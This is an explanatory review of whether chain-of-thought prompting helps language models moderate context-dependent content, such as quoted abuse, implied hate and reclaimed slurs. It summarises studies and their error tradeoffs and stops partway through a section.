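# Chain-of-thought prompting for context-sensitive content moderation, and its limits

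## What does it mean for a language model to reason before it moderates?

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a platform's rules and removing or restricting posts that break them. Platforms automate much of this work, increasingly with large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece and can therefore answer questions in ordinary language. Chain-of-thought prompting gets such a model to write out a series of steps, the chain of thought, before it gives its answer. In moderation, the hope is that these steps will take the circumstances of a post into account, so that the model can tell an insult from a complaint about an insult.

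A moderation decision assigns a label to a post under a policy. The policy is the platform's written rules on what it forbids and which exceptions it allows. The label marks the post as violating or acceptable, sometimes with a category such as hate or harassment. The platform decides separately what to do with a violating post, such as deleting it, hiding it or sending it to a human reviewer. In direct classification, the model gives only the label, without writing out any reasoning first. This is the natural baseline for testing whether reasoning helps.

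### Why the words alone mislead

Early filters looked for forbidden words. Later filters were classifiers, smaller models such as BERT trained on thousands of posts that people had labelled by hand. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that such a classifier may catch a specific insult but miss sarcasm or a coded reference. Classifiers can also flag harmless posts. In an example from *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, the classifier ToxicBERT flags a joking threat to kill someone over unwashed dishes.

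*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the live-streaming platform Twitch, measured how much hate the platform's filter missed and how much harmless speech it blocked. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments into closed test channels and recorded what AutoMod, Twitch's machine-learning filter, blocked at its strictest setting. AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful comments, and only 6% and 7% in two collections of implicit hate, which conveys hostility through hints, irony or argument rather than openly abusive words. When the researchers took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of the group with a slur, it blocked all of them. They also had a language model write harmless educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a moderate setting and 98.5% at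 the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear. These sentences were designed to provoke wrongful blocking, and the rate on ordinary harmless chat was much lower, about 16%. Together, the results strongly suggest that the filter relies heavily on particular words.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms now write their policies into the prompt in plain language and leave the language model to interpret them, while Perspective API, a widely used older scoring service, is being phased out. Cost and speed limit the use of large models. According to Kath and colleagues, large platforms typically keep them for grey-area cases and use smaller, faster models for the rest.

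### Five kinds of context

"Context" covers several different things, and they differ in whether a model can find them in the post.

Quotation is the most visible case. People repeat abusive words to report, discuss or condemn them. Repeating them to condemn them is a form of counterspeech, which is speech that answers or condemns abuse or falsehood. Philosophers distinguish using words to say something from mentioning them, as when someone quotes or discusses them. Platforms draw a similar distinction. Instagram allows hate speech that a user shares to challenge it or raise awareness, and asks the user to make that intent clear, according to the rules quoted in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*. The text usually contains evidence of quotation, such as quotation marks or a verb like "called".

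Some hateful posts imply their point without stating it. Shukla and colleagues found that 89.8% of the hateful comments AutoMod missed contained no profanity. To recognize an implied attack, a reader has to know the stereotype or code word that connects an innocent-looking sentence to its target. A language model may well have learned that connection in training, unless the code is newer than its training data. One moderation practitioner in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) warns that coded language can change faster than people can detect it.

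Speaker identity matters most for reclaimed slurs, words that a group has taken back for its own use but that still hurt when outsiders say them. The 300 posts in Chance and Chang's audit come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), where human annotators from the groups in question were told to assume that the author was also a member, which the text of a post may not confirm. Even with that assumption, the annotators did not all agree. *IYKYK* treats their disagreement as essential to how such words work, since each reader has a different history with the term.

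The meaning of a post also depends on the conversation around it and the events it refers to. "You'll pay for this" is probably a joke after a lost game of chess, but it could be a threat after a restraining order. Shukla and colleagues sent AutoMod 100 hateful messages, and it blocked 35. When they mixed in 100 harmless messages, it blocked the same 35, which suggests that it evaluated each message separately. Human moderators can also lack context because their review tools may not display the surrounding material. Practitioners in *Content Moderation Futures* say that even a solid policy does not help much when the context is unavailable.

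The fifth kind is the platform's own rules, which can differ widely. For example, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma are both guard models, which screen chatbot prompts and replies for harmful content. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers content that demeans or dehumanizes people for their personal characteristics, and Chance and Chang argue that friendly use of a reclaimed word should pass under it. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly names racial slurs, so the same post can be acceptable under Llama Guard 3's policy and doubtful under ShieldGemma's.

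A model can usually recognize quotation from the post, and implication from the post together with what it learned in training. Whoever builds the system has to supply information about the speaker, the conversation, recent events and the rules. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* recommends giving human annotators conversation threads, user history and platform norms, and the same argument applies to models. Reasoning can't replace this information. In a chain of thought, a model can point out that the verdict depends on who is speaking, or it can guess, and the guess may look just as well reasoned. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, agreement with the annotators improved for four systems and worsened for two, and the definitions changed the wording of the models' justifications more than their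 decisions. Such definitions explain what would count as in-group use but don't identify who wrote the post.

### One post under four prompts

Suppose someone posts, "A man at the bus stop called us vermin this morning, in front of my kids. Nobody said a word." The platform forbids comparing people to animals because of their origin, but lets users report or condemn such abuse. This post and the prompts and replies below are invented.

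In direct classification, the prompt contains the post and a question: "Is this hate speech? Answer yes or no." The model returns one word, which may well be correct. But if the answer is "yes", the operator can't tell from the reply whether the word "vermin" was the reason.

The second prompt adds "Let's think step by step." The model might write that the post contains a dehumanizing word, that a stranger used it against the writer, and that the answer is therefore no. Because the instruction doesn't specify which steps to take, the model might equally write that "vermin" is a classic term of dehumanization and that the answer is therefore yes.

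A third form shows the model worked examples that include the reasoning. One might be a headline quoting a politician's insult, with an explanation that the insult is the politician's and the headline only reports it, so the answer is no. The bus-stop post comes after several of these examples, and the model tends to imitate their pattern. *An Investigation of Large Language Models for Real-World Hate Speech Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, using ten examples, half of them hateful. The reasoning in the examples identified the target of a comment and then its disparaging words. Accuracy on 2,000 posts was 0.85, compared with 0.79 for the plain question.

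The fourth form supplies the policy itself and then asks questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the post contain words that demean a group?
2. Are they the writer's own words or someone else's?
3. Does the writer endorse them, report them or condemn them?
4. Does an exception in the policy apply?

Here the model first has to write that the word came from the man at the bus stop and that the writer is reporting it. It then reaches a verdict with the exception in its context.

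The last two forms add more than reasoning. Examples provide information about what counts as a violation, and a policy provides much more, so a better score than direct classification does not show that the written steps caused the improvement. Showing that requires a same-base comparison, an experiment that trains or runs one model with and without written reasoning and changes nothing else.

### From prompts to reasoning models

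The technique comes from work on arithmetic problems. Researchers had already trained models to write intermediate steps, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names the "scratchpad" work of 2021 as an inspiration. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that a prompt could get a model to write these steps without extra training. They wrote eight example problems with the working included, such as one about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3, and placed them before a new problem. In one new problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only the answers. When they included the working, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and answered 9.

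On a standard set of school word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model); smaller models of the time wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than without them. On single-step problems, the gain was very small or negative. Wei and colleagues also ran two controls, in which the model wrote a row of dots in place of steps or wrote its reasoning after the answer. In both, it did about as well as with no reasoning. A model produces its text in order, so an explanation written after a moderation label cannot have shaped that label.

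The phrase "Let's think step by step" comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which used it in place of worked examples. The method took two prompts, one to draw out the reasoning and another to append that reasoning and ask for the answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one arithmetic test but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on a test of everyday common sense. Deciding whether a remark is banter or a threat looks closer to the common-sense test, so the early gains are a poor guide to moderation.

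After 2022, developers began training models to write a chain of thought without being prompted for one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. OpenAI hid the raw chain and showed users a summary. A few months later, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded the first version of the model for giving a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between the right markers, but did not constrain what the reasoning said. Models that write a chain of thought by default are called reasoning models.

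For the newest models, the choice between reasoning and direct classification has partly disappeared. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists reasoning as on by default from Claude 5 onwards and impossible to switch off in Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The model can still skip reasoning on a simple request, and developers see at most a summary written by a different model. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol also don't allow reasoning to be set to "none", and classification is a common use of that setting in models that accept it. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for an earlier generation of reasoning models, calls the instruction "think step by step" unnecessary and warns that it can sometimes hinder performance.

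### How a chain enters the label

A language model assigns probabilities to the texts it might write, and it can write many different chains about the same post. Write r for one such chain. The probability of a label is then

P(label | post) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r | post) × P(label | post, r)

The formula multiplies the probability of each chain the model might write by the probability of the label given that chain, then adds up the results. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes chain-of-thought methods as this kind of average over possible rationales. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the same sum for reasoning models and notes that the result differs from the probability the model would assign without reasoning. For brevity, the formula omits the prompt and the policy, which belong with the post to the right of each bar.

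Suppose that in 80% of its chains for the bus-stop post, the model notes that the writer is reporting the insult, and that after those chains it answers "acceptable" 95% of the time. In the other 20%, it focuses on the word "vermin", and after those it answers "acceptable" 30% of the time. The overall probability of "acceptable" is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.82. The model writes only one chain per run, so the same post can receive different labels on different runs.

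The second factor conditions the label on both the post and the chain, so the label can depend on the post directly as well as through the chain. At one extreme, the label depends only on the chain. At the other, the label would be the same whatever the chain contained, a possibility that researchers have had to test by experiment.

### Counting the errors

Experiments on moderation report a handful of measures, all of which come from four counts. Take 1,000 invented posts, of which 100 break the rules:

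| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of violating posts that the model catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 of 170, or 47%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1; some papers multiply it by 100. Because F1 is close to the lower of the two, a model cannot get a high score by flagging everything or almost nothing. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 89% in this example, while a model that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

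Precision also depends on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, the same recall and false positive rate would yield 8 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, and precision would drop to about 7%. Test sets often contain a much higher share of abuse. In the set Guo and colleagues used to compare their prompts, half the posts were hateful. Precision and F1 scores from such a set will usually be higher than the same system would achieve where abuse is rare.

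F1 also depends on which class a study counts as the target. In Chance and Chang's audit, the guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, along with nearly every derogatory one. Its F1 was 0.00 because the study scored how well each system found reclaimed uses. If the study had scored how well each system found derogatory uses, the same flags would have given WildGuard an F1 well above zero.

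## Can step-by-step prompts stop models from flagging posts that quote or condemn abuse?

A reply disputing the claim that a group is greedy by nature will probably repeat the group's name and the word "greedy", so a model may flag the reply as well as the claim. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models make this mistake, then tried to correct it with a step-by-step prompt. The best model they tested was GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

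### How often models misread a quotation

The researchers took pairs of texts from existing collections. Each hate speech pair contained a hateful statement and a human expert's reply. Each misinformation pair contained a false post about Covid-19 vaccines and a correction by another social media user or a recruited participant. On average, the two texts in a pair shared an unbroken run of 3.44 words.

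In the first task, the models had to decide whether a text used harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.00% of the replies to hate and 23.44% of the corrections. It made the opposite mistake on only about 4% of the original posts. In the second task, moderation, the models had to decide whether the text was hateful or misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.89% of the replies to hate and 10.21% of the corrections, so it often chose the right label even when it mistook mention for use. Perspective API's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate.

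GPT-4 flagged replies to hate more often when they contained quotation marks (2 of 7 posts, or 28.57%) than when they didn't (6 of 83, or 7.23%), even though quotation marks show that the words belong to someone else. With so few posts, the difference could be chance, but corrections of misinformation show the same pattern (25.00% against 9.84%). Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. Flagging also seems to depend on the target group. In a breakdown that evidently draws on a larger sample, GPT-4 flagged 12.15% of replies to hate against Jewish people and 0.76% of replies to hate against migrants.

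GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.78% of the counterspeech it had misread as use rather than mention, compared with 4.54% of the counterspeech it had read correctly. That difference comes almost entirely from misinformation. For hate speech alone, the rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.37). Even a firm link would not prove that one error causes the other, because a convoluted reply may confuse the model on both tasks. A better test is to change how the model handles the distinction and see whether the wrongful flags go away.

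### What the prompt adds

The plain prompt for hate speech defines hateful content in one sentence and asks for a category. The full prompt also defines use and mention, and tells the model that a text is not hateful if it quotes, refers to or paraphrases hate speech in order to counter it. It then gives five worked examples, three hateful statements and two replies that each repeat one of those statements to reject it. Every example includes "Let's think step by step" and brief reasoning before the label.

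Every hateful statement is paired with the reasoning that hateful language "is actively used in order to express hate", and every reply with the reasoning that the language is mentioned to provide a counternarrative. A model that imitates these examples first classifies the language as used or mentioned, then classifies the post as hate speech or not. As a result, only two values of r matter in the formula for how a reasoning chain affects the label, "used" and "mentioned".

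The prompt printed in the paper's appendix also places the "mentioned" reasoning and the answer "not hateful" after the post to be classified. This is presumably a printing error, because a model given the answer would hardly have flagged more than three quarters of the hateful statements.

The researchers also tested the examples without reasoning, and the instruction without examples. These are the results for GPT-4:

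| Prompt | Hate: false positive rate | Hate: recall | Misinformation: false positive rate | Misinformation: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 8.89% | 80.00% | 10.21% | 91.98% |
| Examples only | 5.02% | 79.81% | 5.28% | 86.09% |
| Instruction only | 5.41% | 79.81% | 7.33% | 89.57% |
| All parts, with reasoning | 1.55% | 77.61% | 4.18% | 89.57% |

The false positive rate here covers only counterspeech, not other harmless posts. The two recall figures of 79.81% are probably misprints, since the relative losses reported beside them imply 78.81%.

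### What fewer wrongful flags cost

Given 1,000 replies to hate and 1,000 hateful statements, GPT-4 with the plain question would wrongly flag about 89 replies and miss 200 hateful statements. With the full prompt, it would wrongly flag about 16 replies and miss about 224 hateful statements. This is 73 fewer wrongful flags and 24 more misses, a good trade-off if the two kinds of post are equally common.

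They may not be. For H hateful posts and C counterspeech posts, the full prompt changes the total number of errors by

0.0239 × H − 0.0734 × C

The full prompt and the plain question produce the same total number of errors when H is about three times C. Above that ratio, the full prompt produces more. With 10,000 hateful posts and 1,000 counterspeech posts, for example, it would avoid the same 73 wrongful flags but miss 239 more hateful posts. For misinformation, the break-even ratio is about 2.5 to one.

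Counting errors this way treats a wrongful removal and a missed attack as equally bad. A platform that considers wrongful removals twice as bad can double the second term, which raises the break-even ratio for hate speech to about six to one. The loss of recall is also uncertain. Gligorić and colleagues give a margin of about 7.5 points either way for GPT-4's miss rate on hate speech, three times the loss itself, so the true break-even point could be far from three to one.

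The tradeoff can be much worse with a weaker model. On misinformation, the full prompt cut GPT-3.5's wrongful flags by 73%, but it also cut recall by 27%. For 1,000 corrections and 1,000 false posts, that means roughly 160 fewer corrections wrongly flagged and 235 more false posts missed, so total errors rise even when the two kinds of post are equally common.

People can also exploit the exception. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their prompt might let harmful content through if it is presented as counterspeech, for instance when someone repeats a smear at length and adds a token line of disapproval. Their test set hardly measures this risk. When two annotators checked 160 of the texts, they found that every original post used the harmful language and every reply only mentioned it. Recall could fall further on a platform where people know about the exception and write posts to fit it.

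### How much of the gain comes from the reasoning?

None of the conditions adds step-by-step reasoning alone, and none combines the examples and the instruction without the reasoning. The full prompt may therefore do better than the two partial prompts because it gives more guidance, whether or not that guidance includes reasoning steps. As a rough calculation, if the examples and the instruction reduce wrongful flags independently, so that their effects multiply, the two together would bring the false positive rate down to about 3.1% for hate speech and 3.8% for misinformation. The full prompt's rates were 1.55% and 4.18%. On this assumption, the reasoning halved the remaining wrongful flags for hate speech but did not reduce them for misinformation.

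The hate speech figures are also based on few errors. The reported reductions of 43.48%, 39.13% and 82.61% exactly match 10, 9 and 19 out of 23, so the full prompt seems to have reduced wrongful flags from 23 to 4. But the breakdown by quotation marks implies 90 replies with 8 wrongful flags. The two counts would be compatible if the researchers ran the same replies several times, but the paper does not explain the difference. If the result comes from only 90 separate replies, the improvement is six or seven fewer wrongful flags. The misinformation figures fit a drop from 149 errors to 61, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

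The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a prompt about the difference between using and mentioning abusive language reduces wrongful flags, but it shows little about what the written steps contribute. Later experiments isolate the effect of the reasoning by comparing models built on the same base model.

### When the steps point the wrong way

Swearing causes a similar problem, because a complaint about a late train may contain the same swear word as an attack on a minority. In *Profanity as a cue*, presented at a Japanese conference in March, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models mistake profanity for hate and whether reasoning helps. They used four open models that are small by current standards (8 to 14 billion parameters).

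Part of the test used HateCheck, a collection of short English sentences that each probe one skill of a hate speech detector. The researchers masked the swear words in some sentences and added swear words to others. In harmless sentences, masking swear words sharply raised accuracy and adding them sharply lowered it. The researchers write in the introduction that step-by-step prompting "often amplifies" the models' sensitivity to profanity, but they conclude that it reduced such errors mainly in the larger models and may have made them worse in the smaller ones.

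Results from REACT, a second, multilingual dataset, support the view that reasoning has mixed effects. On harmless posts that contained profanity, reasoning lowered the accuracy of the two smallest models, from 0.92 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.88 to 0.78 for Qwen 3 8B. It raised the accuracy of the other two, from 0.77 to 0.79 for Qwen 3 14B and from 0.83 to 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B.

The wording of the reasoning prompt may explain some of the harm. Its first step is "First, check whether the text contains profanity or offensive language," and only after that should the model decide whether the post is hateful. This draws attention to the cue that misleads the models, whereas the examples of Gligorić and colleagues start with what the writer is doing with the words. Ye and colleagues did not try a reasoning prompt without the profanity check, so their results can't show whether smaller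 models would also lose accuracy with better steps.

The two studies agree more closely when the prompt includes worked examples. In the REACT test, adding reasoning to these prompts raised accuracy on harmless profanity for three of the four models and lowered it by only 0.01 for the fourth, but all four caught less of the hate that contained no profanity, by 8 to 16 points. GPT-4 showed a similar tradeoff on counterspeech, with fewer wrongful flags but more misses.

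Step-by-step reasoning can also lead a model to guess when the context lacks the answer. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, using questions about stereotypes rather than moderation. One question describes a Mormon man and a Hindu man talking about their families and asks which of them has more than one wife, but the text doesn't include the answer. When asked directly, the model answered that there was not enough information. After "Let's think step by step", it wrote that Mormonism allows polygamy and Hinduism does not, and chose the Mormon man.

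Shaikh and colleagues used three collections of such questions and three versions of GPT-3 from 2022. On average, the phrase lowered the share of correct "unknown" answers by 8.8 percentage points. The share fell by about 18 points for the middle version but rose slightly on average for the newest, whose results varied widely between tests. They also tried instructing the models to treat groups equally and to choose "unknown" when information was missing. With that instruction, reasoning lowered the newest version's share of correct answers by only about 1 point.

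These models are too old to show how often a current model would guess. The result still suggests that a moderation prompt asking for steps should also let the model conclude that it lacks information, for example about the speaker.

### Newer tests of quotation

Tests from 2026 suggest that quotation is easier for recent models, at least in simple sentences. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In the part of the test about use and mention, the sentences in each pair contain the same slur and differ only in framing. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so a model that labels everything acceptable gets half of these sentences right but none of the pairs. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs.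 A recent large language model labelled all 416 sentences in the full test correctly, but it had already seen the test's design, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat its score as an optimistic ceiling.

Their labels also show that recognizing a mention doesn't always determine whether a post is acceptable. The test counts "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" as acceptable but "She was called [slur]" as misogynistic, although the second sentence only reports what someone said. The large language model marked two sentence patterns of this kind as borderline. The bus-stop post also reports an insult without explicitly condemning it, and is acceptable only because the invented policy protects reports. If the policy protected only condemnation, a model could correctly recognize the quotation and still have to flag the post.

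The problem appears to persist outside English. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built a HateCheck-style test for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese whose harmless cases include sentences that quote or counter hate. They report that the models they tested struggled with counterspeech and that slang was the hardest category.

Another approach, *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026), has a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about a post, each independently, so an early mistake can't influence later answers as it can in a chain. The questions include whether the post targets a protected group, whether it expresses hostility, and whether the speaker endorses the hateful content or only quotes or condemns it. A small decision tree then turns the answers into a verdict. The system was less accurate than conventionally trained models on data like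 their training data, but its performance held up better on other datasets. Because the tree is trained on labelled posts, comparing the system with a plain prompt would not show how much the separate questions contribute.

### Reclaimed slurs and dialect

Asking whether a word is used or mentioned helps only if the writer is mentioning it. Someone who reclaims a slur uses it, and someone who writes in a dialect that filters associate with abuse uses their ordinary words. In both cases, the correct answer to the first step is "used". In the worked examples of Gligorić and colleagues, that answer always leads to the label "hateful".

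In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested how models judge reclaimed slurs when the prompt states whether the author belongs to the targeted group. They turned tweets by non-binary users into 109 templates and inserted different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether the resulting posts would be harmful if written by a member of the targeted group, and if written by an outsider. The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

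The researchers compared three prompts: one without the author's identity, one that stated it, and one that also gave four worked examples with explanations. Adding the examples and explanations to the identity prompt raised GPT-3.5's F1 on posts by members of the group from 0.39 to 0.47. LLaMA 2's rose from 0.30 to 0.53, while Mistral's fell from 0.36 to 0.30. Even LLaMA 2's precision was only 0.40, so three of every five flags were wrong. Because the examples and explanations were added together, it is again unclear how much the reasoning itself contributed.

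Dorn and colleagues found the lowest scores on 464 posts whose wording clearly showed that the author belonged to the group, where the best F1 was 0.24. This figure understates how useful the prompt was, because very few of these posts were harmful, which lowers precision. The recall figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that about 15 posts were harmful. Precision and recall together imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts with the first prompt, 35% when the prompt stated the author's identity, and 22% with the examples and explanations. This is a large improvement, but GPT-3.5 also missed more of the harmful posts by outsiders. Its recall on those posts fell from 0.80 to 0.53, while LLaMA 2 showed no such loss.

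A platform rarely has reliable information about a speaker's identity, and estimating it from the text may add little because the estimate provides no independent evidence about the speaker. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a shared research task on finding reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, where reclaimed uses were far rarer than other uses. For their entry, described in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained one model to predict whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community and passed what it had learned to a second model. On Italian and Spanish tweets, the combination did about as well as a strong baseline.

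The audit by Chance and Chang covers somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o, but does not test chain-of-thought prompting, because its prompt asks for the label before the explanation. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority was low, between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The added sentence lowered the model's violation scores by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to general leniency rather than a better reading of the posts. Leniency improves results on this test because about 59% of its posts are reclaimed uses.

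Recent work documents dialect bias but doesn't test whether step-by-step prompts reduce it. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes 2019 research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that an older classifier, toxic-bert, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in Standard American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), differences in grammar and word choice can produce extra flags even if a text never mentions race.

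A chain of thought might help with posts in a dialect if the model recognized an expression as ordinary in that dialect. But the model might equally treat the expression as hostile and give a fluent reason for the mistake. To find out, researchers would need to run the same model with and without reasoning on pairs of posts that say the same thing in two dialects.

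## Can reasoning find hostility that a post only implies?

Every sentence in an implicitly hateful post may look acceptable, because the writer leaves the reader to draw the hostile conclusion. When a post quotes abuse, by contrast, the abusive words are visible and the model has to identify who said them.

### The step the reader supplies

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, use a theory of argument to describe how such posts work. The post combines a value that most people share with a claim about a group, and the reader completes the argument. One of their examples runs roughly as follows:

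1. Groups that increase crime harm the community (a shared value, stated in the post).
2. This group increases crime in our town (a claim, stated in the post).
3. So this group harms our community (unstated).
4. Whatever causes harm should be controlled (an unstated rule).
5. So this group should be expelled (the unstated conclusion).

A filter that looks for slurs or threats finds nothing in the first two lines. Chain-of-thought prompting seems well suited to this problem because a model that writes out the other three lines has the hostile conclusion in its context when it chooses a label. But the fifth line doesn't necessarily follow from the first two. Someone who believes the first two might want more police patrols or better schools, and a model that always infers the most hostile conclusion will wrongly flag that person's post.

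### How far detection falls

The benchmark contains 4,745 such arguments about 28 target groups, each matched with an openly hateful post that takes the same position. Each argument has three versions. The first names the group, the second refers to it in code, and the third reads like a casual post with a disclaimer. In the first version of an argument about Muslim women, the speaker observes that secular states have rejected headscarves. In the third, the speaker first denies any objection to personal beliefs, then suggests there may be a reason for the bans.

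Su and colleagues tested 12 systems, including older classifiers, guard models and general language models. These are the percentages of posts that the systems flagged as hateful:

| System | Open hostility | Implied, group named | Implied, group coded | Implied, with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
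| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, did worse than the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that generic chain of thought is not enough. But the two models come from different companies and differ in far more than reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

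The figures also overstate the fall. Su and colleagues kept an openly hateful post only if at least eight of eleven detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors were among the twelve systems tested, which raises the detection rate for open posts. Some of the implied posts may also not be hateful. Three trained annotators checked 500 arguments in all three versions, and at least two of them could infer a hostile position in 85% of the first version, 76% of the second and 64% of the third. A system that agreed perfectly with the annotators would therefore flag only about 64% of the posts with disclaimers.

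Whether a missed post counts as an error depends on the policy. Su and colleagues call these posts "policy-compliant" because they avoid explicit violations such as slurs and threats, so a platform that forbids only open attacks would be right to leave many of them up. The test prompt also covered calls to exclude people or remove their rights. Detection was lowest for posts about politics and social class, where hostility often takes the form of a policy proposal and resembles ordinary debate.

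### What a correct step is worth

To find out why models miss implied hostility, Su and colleagues gave three small models some of the unstated lines. When the prompt contained only the post, Gemma 3 4B flagged 42.0% of the posts with disclaimers, Llama 3.2 3B 30.4% and Qwen3 4B 23.0%. When the prompt also contained the unstated claim that the group does harm (line 3 in the example), Qwen3 4B flagged 92.4%. Adding the unstated rule (line 4) raised this only to 94.2%. The other two models also improved with each addition, on all three versions of the posts.

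Su and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize hate but fail to make the connecting inference. The results show that a correct chain of reasoning helps a model a great deal, but not that a model can write one itself. The supplied lines openly accuse a group of doing harm, so the model no longer has to infer anything. Qwen3 4B flagged 93.5% of the openly hateful posts, almost the same rate as when it received these lines.

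The supplied lines may also have led models to flag posts wrongly. Qwen3 4B flagged 94.2% of the posts with disclaimers, although the annotators saw hostility in only 64% of their sample. Attaching a hostile inference to harmless posts would have been a useful control, because it would have shown whether the models flagged those too.

### Supplying new words and background

A model can't work out what a post implies if it doesn't know the words or events involved. *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes HateGuard, a system for detecting hostility that follows sudden events. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, people began to attack "antimaskers" as a group and coined the insult "maskhole". Retraining a classifier on such posts can take months. HateGuard instead adds the new targets and insults to a chain-of-thought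 prompt, without changing the language model.

The researchers collected 31,549 tweets about the pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine. Crowdworkers labelled 4,000 of them and judged 1,647 hateful. HateGuard did between 10.59% and 88% better than earlier models, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effects of the new vocabulary and the language model. The labelling instructions defined hate as derogatory language directed at a person or group. A list of new insults helps detect such posts, but it doesn't help detect a hostile argument that contains no insult.

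A language model can also write the background itself. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to explain the names, events and implied meanings in each post, without mentioning hate speech. A small classifier trained on labelled posts then received both the post and the explanation. On Latent Hatred, a collection of 21,480 tweets from accounts linked to hate groups, the explanations raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.75. Gemini scored 0.70 when asked directly whether each tweet was hate speech. On a collection of memes, half of them misogynous, the explanations raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, but Gemini's direct answers scored 0.86.

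The explanations clearly helped the small classifier. Encoding the post and the explanation separately gave the best results, while having Gemini rewrite the tweets to include the background lowered F1 to 0.71. Brook and Markov did not give Gemini its own explanations before asking it for a label, so we can't tell from their results whether writing the background first would help Gemini label posts.

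*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) takes the background from Wikipedia. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the post and, if uncertain, can consult a second copy that has received Wikipedia material about the targeted group. The first copy then makes the final decision. For a post calling for America to return to "how things were in the South before", the material would cover slavery and segregation.

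The researchers tested the system on short texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset, with 100 texts about each of six groups. Because they also tested simpler prompts on the same family of models and reported both kinds of error, their results are unusually informative:

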